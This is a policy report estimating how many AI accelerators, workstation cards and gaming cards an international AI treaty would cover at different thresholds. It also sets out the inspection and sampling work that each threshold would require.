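# How Many Chips an AI Treaty Would Cover at Different Thresholds, and the Inspection Work Each Implies

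## What a coverage threshold does and how chips are measured

Developers train modern AI models by having computers adjust billions of numerical parameters, over weeks or months, until the model predicts its training data well. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes 10^24 FLOP or more, which only large numbers of specialized chips can perform in a reasonable time.

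Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit such training. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

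A treaty of this kind needs a coverage threshold, the level of performance or size at which a chip, cluster or facility becomes subject to the treaty's duties. Most large training runs use data-center accelerators, chips built for AI or scientific computing in servers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. But workstation cards (professional graphics cards for desktop computers and small servers, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO line) and gaming cards (consumer graphics processors sold as separate boards or inside laptops) can do the same arithmetic. Lowering the threshold far enough would therefore extend the treaty from server halls to people's homes.

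### Why inspectors need to know where chips are

A limit on training operations is hard to verify because nobody can see an operation from outside the building. Scher and colleagues therefore base their verification scheme on chips, which are physical objects that can be tracked as they are made, sold and installed. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them, so a treaty body that knows where the chips are can go on to check what they are doing.

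Scher and colleagues doubt that having chips report on themselves remotely would work yet, because an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install the new firmware. They also argue against tracking only newly made chips. Although new production will soon dwarf the existing stock, they say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. This seems right, and it means that a threshold covering 99% of chips could still leave out enough hardware for a prohibited run.

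Rules on how people use chips also depend on coverage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses checks that would classify the work running on monitored chips. It notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so these checks would give high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters were already monitored.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into stopping violations at monitored sites, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that lowering the threshold makes the first two jobs more expensive but not impossible, since a treaty body can track each chip from the factory onward. Hidden chips become harder to find because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out, so below some size the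 search stops working. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics processors, so the lowest thresholds are probably even harder to enforce than their argument implies.

### Chips, clusters, facilities and the duties attached to them

Whether a treaty covers a chip depends partly on whether its threshold applies to individual chips, clusters or facilities. A treaty that covers every chip at least as fast as an H100 would cover a single H100 in a university laboratory. A treaty that covers only clusters of more than 16 H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft, would not, unless the laboratory owned many more. Nor would a treaty that covers only facilities with more than 1,000 H100s.

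A per-chip threshold is the easiest to apply, because the model number is enough to determine whether a chip is covered, even before it leaves the factory. US export controls use this kind of performance threshold. But a per-chip threshold ignores quantity, so one chip just above it is covered while ten thousand just below it are not.

A cluster threshold applies to the combined capacity of chips that work together, so a large number of weaker chips can exceed it. A set of chips that exceeds the treaty's limit is a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because they see no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and summing capacity means they don't have to draw one. However, someone must find out how the chips are connected and who controls them. The draft forbids owners from splitting a cluster to stay under the limit, but an inspector would still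 have to notice the split. A facility threshold counts everything at one site. It produces the shortest list of places to visit but leaves the most hardware uncovered.

Covered hardware can be subject to three duties. The first is declaration, which means reporting the type, number and location of chips to a treaty body. The MIRI draft requires each country to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register includes serial numbers where available and details of how the chips connect.

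Tracking means keeping a current record of each chip's location, using sales records, serial numbers or signals from the chip. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, and the treaty body must approve the move. A broken chip stays in the record until the treaty body certifies its destruction, because otherwise someone could explain a missing chip by claiming it had broken.

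An inspection is a visit to confirm that declared chips are present, or that a site holds no undeclared ones. The second task is much more open-ended because the inspector has no list to check against.

None of these duties alone establishes what a chip is computing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish verifying a chip's location from verifying who uses it and for what. A chip can be in the right building while a prohibited customer rents it over the internet. They wrote about export controls, but suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

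Different duties can also have different thresholds. A treaty could require countries to declare every H100 but send inspectors only to large sites. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach. It applies registration and inspection to covered clusters, while for chips outside those clusters, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone is assembling a new cluster.

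### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

A threshold needs a unit. Operations per second is a better unit than the number of chips, because a new accelerator can do many times the work of an old one. But the unit must also specify which operations, because a chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, for instance, or in 8, and shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process.

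Total processing performance (TPP) deals with this by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. The MIRI draft gives the formula as:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate step contains two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The formula uses only the "dense" (or "non-sparse") speed. It excludes the higher figure that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

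The H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic it runs about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 (own calculation). The two results nearly agree. TPP is attractive because the choice of format hardly affects the result for a chip that doubles its speed whenever the numbers halve in length.

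(One trap for readers of the MIRI draft: 15,824 appears there with two meanings. It is the TPP of one H100, and it is also the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 16 bits and multiplying by 16 chips happen to give the same number.)

Most estimates of the world's computing power use a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Sources differ on which number format they use to compare chips. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's in its *AI Chip Sales* database. By that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that the major laboratories now widely use them for both training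 and running models.

The two definitions give similar results for most chips, but they differ when a chip's speed does not rise in the usual proportion with lower-precision numbers. A chip that matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but gained no speed from 8-bit numbers would count as one H100-equivalent in the MIRI draft and as half of one in Epoch AI's data (own calculation). A treaty would have to settle this in its text, because manufacturers could otherwise design chips to exploit the difference.

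Both units measure a chip's peak speed on paper, and Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy. A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, also takes those qualities into account when comparing chips for running finished models. The MIRI draft adds a separate memory limit to its cluster definition to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. Operations per second are still the natural starting point for a rule about training, because the training limit is itself a number of operations.

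### Covering too much and covering too little

A threshold can cover too much. Each additional chip must be registered and its transfers recorded, and inspectors may have to visit each additional site. The rules also burden owners, many of whom could not train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues wanted their limit high enough that ordinary people would not break it by accident. They are unsure whether monitoring consumer computers is feasible, and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

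The opposite error is covering too little, which leaves uncovered compute, meaning computing capacity that no treaty duty reaches because it lies below the threshold or because its owner never declared it. Lowering the threshold directly reduces only the first kind. Suppose a treaty drops its facility threshold from 1,000 H100s to 50. Thousands of small sites are now covered on paper, but if the treaty body cannot find a 50-chip site whose owner doesn't declare it, some of that capacity has only moved from "below the threshold" to "undeclared". The lower threshold certainly adds work, but how much coverage it adds depends on detecting undeclared sites.

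The right threshold also falls over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing required falls threefold each year, and infer that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as hardware. Without such a restriction, a threshold that was about right at signing would be too high within a year or two.

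### A yardstick for uncovered compute

"Two percent of world capacity" says little about danger. A more useful question is how large a training run the uncovered chips could complete. Scher and colleagues supply the assumptions for an answer: 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed on average. They call these parameters "realistic but optimistic". With 100 days of training, the sum for one H100 is:

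1,979 trillion operations a second × 0.5 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.55 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^24 by that figure gives about 117 H100s. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 1,170, and a run of 10^26 about 11,700 (own calculations). The draft treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the per-chip figure and the treaty's limits use the same unit.

Assuming 100 days of training is a choice, though a fairly ordinary one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean government-backed model, describes a plan for about 70 days of training. Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers not to train for more than about nine months. A violator who trained for nine months would need only about 43 H100s for 10^24 operations, while using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization would raise the 100-day requirement from 117 H100s to about 390 (own calculations). The 117-chip figure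 is toward the low, cautious end of that range, where a treaty body would presumably want it.

These amounts can be compared with real models. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, the standard approximation for training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, which comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. The smaller V4-Flash comes to about 2.5 × 10^24. These figures exclude training after the main run. For models whose developers disclose less, Epoch AI estimates the total from hardware, cost or test scores, and its estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table also uses DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash,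 from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 100 days (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Yardstick, lowest level** | 10^24 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 290 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | 505 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1,130 |
| **Yardstick, middle level** | 10^25 | 1,170 |
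| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,460 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7,490 |
| **Yardstick, highest level** | 10^26 | 11,700 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 58,500 |

So 10^24 is a small run by 2026 standards, and the MIRI draft would prohibit every model in the table. The Korean project planned to use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each counts as 2.3 H100s and the yardstick's other assumptions apply, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations over the project's 70 days (own calculation). A few racks of servers would therefore exceed the draft's limit sevenfold.

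The highest level in the table is probably well behind the current frontier. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10^27 operations, equivalent to 117,000 H100s running for 100 days (own calculation).

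The lower levels can still be harmful, because uncovered compute that looks modest against this year's frontier may be enough to reproduce an earlier year's. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Both models date from 2026, and by the approximation above, V4.1-Flash's main training run took less than half as many operations as V4-Pro's.

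The yardstick is best read as an upper bound. If a threshold left 100,000 H100-equivalents uncovered, they could complete eight runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days if they were all in one warehouse (own calculation). They would have great trouble completing even one if they were scattered over 50,000 homes and offices with ordinary internet connections, because chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. The total matters, but so does how easily someone could gather or link the chips.

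## How many accelerators, workstation cards and gaming cards exist

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, and manufacturers seldom publish how many they sell, so estimates of the world's stock rely on company revenue, market research and occasional remarks by executives. These estimates suggest that buyers had received about 31 million data-center accelerators by September 2026, and that desktop computers contained roughly 170 to 210 million discrete graphics cards. The accelerators hold most of the computing capacity, though by less than one might expect.

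### How Epoch AI counts accelerators

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different procedure for each chip designer, because the companies disclose different things.

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-center computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives said on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. That is about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

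Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million of these chips outside China, along with 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, a small error for an outsider's estimate.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes) because he counted each of the two pieces of silicon inside a package as a GPU. If a treaty required countries to declare their "GPUs" without defining the word, one country could report twice as many as another for the same hardware.

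Google does not disclose TPU volumes, so Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom accelerators made up roughly $13 billion of that, and Google probably paid about $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for 1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

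The TPU estimate also depends on which models Google bought, since it pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for a v7. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about this mix and about Broadcom's margins. According to its *Changelog*, this raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only about 5%.

AMD does not separate its accelerators from its server processors in most quarters, so Epoch AI has to guess the accelerators' share of revenue, then divide by price to estimate how many were sold. It has no revenue figures for the Chinese company Huawei, so it combines other analysts' estimates. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend accelerators, while the investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000 and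 suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

Counting chips is much easier when a company publishes its unit sales, as Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does. It reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small embedded chips to get 110,232 units of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590.

### How far the estimates can be wrong

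Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each figure where it can. To calculate these intervals, it assigns a range to each uncertain input, such as price or revenue share, draws values from those ranges many times, and records how the chip counts vary. Epoch AI says most of the intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate.

These intervals reflect uncertainty about the inputs and are of little help if the method itself is wrong. For example, Epoch AI first estimated from satellite images and company statements about two large data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In a note beside the figures in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments exceeded 2 million. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A typical interval around 2.5 million would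 have had a lower bound of about 1.7 million (own calculation), which is above the true figure.

Nvidia's numbers are more reliable, since Huang's disclosures support them. But for Huawei, or any designer whose government would rather not disclose its chip stock, an error as large as the one for Trainium2 seems quite possible. A treaty body that compared declarations with outside estimates would need to allow for discrepancies of hundreds of thousands of chips.

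### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It thinks chips from all other designers together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. These designers may account for a larger share of the number of chips, because some make many weak ones. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, and Epoch AI thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

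Epoch AI omits two products from designers it does cover. It counts no sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade server card, because it found little information about those sales. It also leaves out Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

The figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Nvidia first shipped the A100, the H100's predecessor, in June 2020, so its figures exclude many of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022. If sales had risen steadily from zero to that level over the preceding year and a half, Nvidia would have sold about 0.7 million A100s before the data begin (own estimate).

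The V100, the A100's predecessor, falls almost entirely outside the data. Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal years 2018 to 2020 was roughly $8 billion. If V100s made up half to three quarters of that at about $9,000 each, Nvidia sold 400,000 to 700,000 of them (own estimate).

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, so many V100s have probably been retired and some A100s are being retired now. The omission barely affects total capacity, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. It matters more for a threshold low enough to cover these older models, since a treaty body would be looking for chips that may be in service, in storage or in a landfill.

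The estimates also count chips when they are delivered, so some of the newest will still be in boxes or in buildings without enough power to run them.

### Accelerators by designer and model

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now gives about 20 million for sales through the end of 2025, mainly because it includes one more quarter of sales. In the same unit, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, and 579,000 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei combined.

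Adding those figures to Epoch AI's estimates for earlier periods, with the corrected Trainium2 number, gives 20.5 million at the end of 2025 (own calculation). Nvidia accounts for 13.6 million of that and Google for 3.8 million. AMD has about 1.2 million, Amazon 1.1 million and Huawei 0.7 million, while Cambricon has less than 0.1 million. (As for who holds the chips, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity.)

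Two groups of chips can be similar in number but very different in total computing power. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell chips, and Google had acquired about 2.4 million units of the TPU v5e, a small chip for running finished models. The Blackwells add up to 6.4 million H100-equivalents and the v5es to less than 0.5 million (own calculations). Registering each group would take similar effort under a treaty that covered both.

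Counting chips also overstates the importance of Nvidia's H20 for training. Nvidia designed it for China and made it much slower at arithmetic than the H100 to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 0.22 million H100s (own calculation). Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends, split about evenly between the 910B and the faster 910C, are equivalent to 0.7 million H100s.

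Even the speed of Chinese chips is uncertain. Published figures for variants of the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400. For the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI quotes a TPP of 4,493 from Bernstein, but it also gives a 16-bit speed that implies 5,520 and an 8-bit speed that implies 4,096 (own calculations). If the per-chip threshold fell in this range, whether these chips were covered would depend on which specification the treaty body accepted, so it would probably have to test them.

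### The total in September 2026

The model-by-model figures behind these sums end in late 2025, and sales have grown quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the 4.5 million H100-equivalents added in the last quarter of 2025 would be followed by about 22 million over the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 42 million (own calculation).

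A second method gives the same answer. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The calculations above put the stock in September 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, and 2.6 times that is about 42 million (own calculation). But both growth rates come from Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

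Jon Peddie Research, a firm that studies the graphics industry, offers a more independent check. In *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, Peddie (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped 3.75 million data-center GPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second. Combined with his growth rate for the second quarter, this implies about 9.3 million in the first nine months of the year (own calculation). If each were as fast as a Blackwell chip, they would add 23 million H100-equivalents, excluding TPUs, and the world total would be close to 50 million.

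That is probably too high. Peddie's count may include weaker server cards that Epoch AI leaves out, and it may count two GPUs per package, as Huang does. At the low end, the total would be about 34 million if sales had stayed flat after 2025. A reasonable central estimate is therefore 42 million, within a range of 35 to 50 million (own estimate). Chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track could raise the total by as much as a tenth.

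The total is about 31 million chips, with a plausible range of 27 to 35 million. This assumes that the average accelerator sold in 2026 has the computing power of 2.2 H100s (own estimate). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. Rubin, the faster generation that follows Nvidia's Blackwell, had no recorded sales by the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter in July, according to Epoch AI.

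### Gaming cards sold and in use

Jon Peddie Research tracks shipments of graphics boards, the separate cards that plug into desktop computers. It reports shipments of 11.2 million boards in the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*) and 12.5 million in the second (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). The second-quarter figure was a 10% increase, which implies about 11.4 million in the first quarter (own calculation). Peddie attributes the third-quarter decline partly to AI, because demand from data centers absorbed the supply of memory chips and pushed card prices beyond what many buyers would pay. Peddie adds that some gamers had bought early to avoid the increases.

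These are shipments from suppliers, so they include boards that shops and computer makers still hold. They are also less exact than they look. Peddie's two November reports, published a week apart, put the fall in desktop board shipments from the second quarter to the third at 4% in one and 9.9% in the other.

The 11.2 million figure almost certainly excludes data-center boards, although they appear in both reports. Peddie states that his wider total for PC graphics excludes data-center GPUs. If the board figure did include them, the remaining boards would have fallen from about 9.6 million to 7.5 million in one quarter, a drop of 22% (own calculation), which is inconsistent with both reports. Peddie's data-center GPUs and Epoch AI's accelerators are mostly the same chips, so adding the two would double count them. The inventory below counts them once, from Epoch AI's data.

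**Laptop chips.** Peddie's total of 72.8 million PC GPUs in the third quarter includes graphics built into ordinary processors, which are too weak to matter here. He does not give a separate number for gaming chips in laptops, but his other figures constrain it. Suppliers shipped 61.4 million PC processors. If every one had built-in graphics, then 72.8 − 61.4 = 11.4 million GPUs would be separate ones, and the 11.2 million desktop boards would account for nearly all of them. Each processor without built-in graphics leaves room for one more separate GPU:

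laptop GPUs = 0.2 million + processors without built-in graphics

If 20% to 40% of the quarter's 17.4 million desktop processors lacked integrated graphics and all laptop processors had it, laptops received between 3.7 and 7.2 million separate GPUs (own estimate). This range comes from subtracting large numbers, so small errors in Peddie's totals would shift it noticeably.

Peddie has forecast an installed base of 193 million boards in 2030. He assumed that annual sales would fall by 2.5% a year, but in his November report he expects them to fall by 9.1% a year, from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. The 2030 forecast is therefore probably too high.

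The forecast still implies how long he expects a board to stay in use. With sales shrinking 2.5% a year from 44.8 million, a base of 193 million in 2030 equals the last 4.7 years of sales. Suppliers shipped about 80 million boards between January 2025 and September 2026. If they shipped 30 to 45 million a year before that, the same lifespan means about 170 to 210 million are now in use. For laptops, that lifespan and the quarterly range above give 70 to 135 million (own estimates).

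Most of these are modest cards. The calculations here assume that an average desktop board has a TPP of 500 to 1,200, roughly the level of Nvidia's cheaper models, and that a laptop chip has 400 to 900. On these assumptions, and with the two fastest models (covered in the next part) included, gaming hardware totals 8 to 24 million H100-equivalents (own estimate), or between a fifth and more than half of all accelerator capacity.

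This is more than Epoch AI's treatment implies. Epoch AI leaves out consumer chips partly because data-center sales have recently made up close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue. But revenue understates gaming cards' share of computing power, because they are cheap for their speed. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, launched at $1,999 and does 8-bit work at 0.42 times the speed of an H100, or about $4,700 per H100-equivalent. For the B200, at the $37,000 that Epoch AI assumes, the figure is about $14,600 (own calculations). Gaming cards also accumulate, with tens of millions added each year.

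Epoch AI is right, though, that gaming cards are much less suited to major AI work. They have less memory than accelerators and slow connections to one another. Nvidia also halves their peak speed when they add numbers at the higher precision that training normally uses. The gaming total is best treated as an upper limit that no real developer could approach.

### The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090

Among gaming cards, two Nvidia models come closest to accelerators in speed, so a treaty body would want separate counts of them, but Nvidia doesn't publish any. The best public clue is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the game store Steam. The survey lists the share of participating computers that contain each graphics card.

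Turning a share into a number of cards requires the number of active computers. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, and Steam has probably grown since. The estimates here assume 130 to 190 million computers, with an RTX 4090 in 0.7 to 1.1% of them and an RTX 5090 in 0.2 to 0.6%. The assumed shares are meant to bracket the survey's 2025 readings and allow for later sales of the RTX 5090. These ranges give 0.9 to 2.1 million RTX 4090s and 0.3 to 1.1 million RTX 5090s (own estimates).

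Estimates based on the survey can be wrong for several reasons. Participation is voluntary, and shares shift from month to month as the mix of countries and internet cafés in the sample changes. If a card is in one of every 200 computers, a small shift can change its estimate by a large fraction. Someone who uses two computers may also count as one user.

For a treaty, the worst problem is that Steam sees only computers on which people play games. A company that installs a thousand RTX 4090s in servers to train models adds nothing to the survey, and those are exactly the cards an inspector would most like to find. The upper ends of the ranges should therefore be higher, perhaps 2.5 million and 1.5 million. (Laptops sold with an "RTX 4090" contain a smaller, slower chip. The survey lists them separately, and they belong with the laptop total.)

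### Workstation cards

Workstation cards have the weakest data of the three classes. Epoch AI does not track them. Peddie's total for PC graphics includes GPUs in workstations. His board count probably includes them too, so adding workstation cards to the board count would likely count them twice.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how many workstation cards exist. The company reports them under "professional visualization", which brought in roughly $10 billion over the five fiscal years to January 2026. Prices run from a few hundred dollars for a basic card to more than $8,000 for the RTX PRO 6000. An average price of $1,000 would mean 10 million cards, and averages between $700 and $2,000 would mean 5 to 14 million (own estimate). This estimate wrongly counts some revenue from products that are not cards, and it leaves out cards sold since January.

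Only the top models approach the speed of an accelerator. These are the RTX 6000 Ada, which Nvidia launched in late 2022, and its successor, the RTX PRO 6000. If they sold for about $7,000 each and brought in a fifth to a third of the segment's revenue after launch, Nvidia had sold 200,000 to 300,000 by January 2026. Allowing for sales since then, the range is 200,000 to 500,000 (own estimate). Nvidia also makes a server version of the RTX PRO 6000, which it probably records as data-center revenue. The same chip can therefore be a workstation card or a data-center accelerator depending on its board, so a treaty that relied on product categories would have to specify which category applies.

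### The inventory

The table lists accelerators by model up to late 2025 (September for AMD, October for Nvidia, early November for Google and December for the rest) and groups later sales in one row. Each model's range runs from the sum of the low ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals to the sum of the high ends, so it is somewhat wider than a true 90% interval. All totals are this report's own calculations.

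For most accelerators, the TPP is Epoch AI's H100-equivalent rating multiplied by 15,832. Epoch AI rates Blackwell chips by their speed in Nvidia's combined systems, where they run about 10% faster than a B200 sold alone. The V100, TPU v4 and MI250X run no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, so their TPP is based on their 16-bit speed and is higher than this multiplication would give.

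The TPP of gaming and workstation cards comes from Nvidia's advertised speeds, after removing the doubling for skipped zeros. For example, Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its dense speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, and its TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is the fast stacked memory that most accelerators use, and GDDR is the cheaper memory found on graphics cards.

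| Model | Class | TPP | Memory | Estimated units (millions) | Total H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, B300 | Accelerator | 40,000 | HBM | 2.5 (2.2–3.0) | 6.4 |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | Accelerator | 15,832 | HBM | 4.4 (3.7–5.2) | 4.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | Accelerator | 2,368 | HBM | 1.5 (1.2–1.9) | 0.22 |
| Nvidia A100, A800, sold since 2022 | Accelerator | 4,992 | HBM | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 0.32 |
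| Nvidia A100, sold before 2022 | Accelerator | 4,992 | HBM | about 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia V100 | Accelerator | 2,000 | HBM | 0.4–0.7 sold, fewer in use | under 0.05 |
| Google TPU v7 | Accelerator | 36,900 | HBM | 0.08 (0.04–0.12) | 0.19 |
| Google TPU v6e | Accelerator | 14,700 | HBM | 2.3 (1.7–2.9) | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | Accelerator | 7,300 | HBM | 0.7 (0.4–1.0) | 0.31 |
| Google TPU v5e | Accelerator | 3,100 | HBM | 2.4 (1.6–3.3) | 0.47 |
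| Google TPU v4, v4i | Accelerator | 4,400 (v4), 2,200 (v4i) | HBM | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Accelerator | 10,700 | HBM | 1.4 | 0.94 |
| Amazon Trainium1, Inferentia | Accelerator | about 3,000 | mostly HBM | 0.2–1.0 | 0.04–0.19 |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | Accelerator | 36,900–40,300 | HBM | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X | Accelerator | 20,900 | HBM | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 0.77 |
| AMD MI300A | Accelerator | 15,700 | HBM | 0.11 | 0.11 |
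| AMD MI250X | Accelerator | 6,100 | HBM | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Accelerator | 12,500–12,800 | HBM | 0.65 (0.5–0.8) | 0.50 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Accelerator | 5,120 (variants 4,480–6,400) | HBM | 0.6 (0.5–0.8) | 0.21 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Accelerator | 4,493 (4,096–5,520) | HBM | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| **All models, sold from late 2025 to September 2026** | Accelerator | mostly above 30,000 | mostly HBM | about 11 | about 25 (18–33) |
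| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 8,000 and 5,800 | GDDR | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.25 |
| Other workstation cards | Workstation | up to about 4,200 | mostly GDDR | 5–14 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | GDDR | 0.7 (0.3–1.5) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,284 | GDDR | 1.5 (0.9–2.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) |
| Other desktop boards in use | Gaming | mostly below 3,700 | mostly GDDR | 155–200 | 5–15 |
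| Separate GPUs in laptops | Gaming | mostly below 2,000 | GDDR | 70–135 | 2–8 |

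## How inspection work grows with the number of chips and sites

Inspectors could not examine all 31 million accelerators, but a few thousand checks of chips picked at random from a complete register can show with high confidence that no large group has gone missing. The number of checks needed depends on the total computing capacity of the registered chips and how much of it could disappear before a treaty body would be concerned.

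### The sampling rule

Suppose a country has declared N chips and secretly moved d of them elsewhere. An inspector picks an entry from the register at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that the chip is there is 1 − d/N. After n independent picks, the chance that every requested chip was there, and the inspector noticed nothing, is:

(1 − d/N)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this must be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives:

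n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d/N)

When d is a small fraction of N, ln(1 − d/N) is very close to −d/N. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the rule becomes:

n ≈ 3N/d

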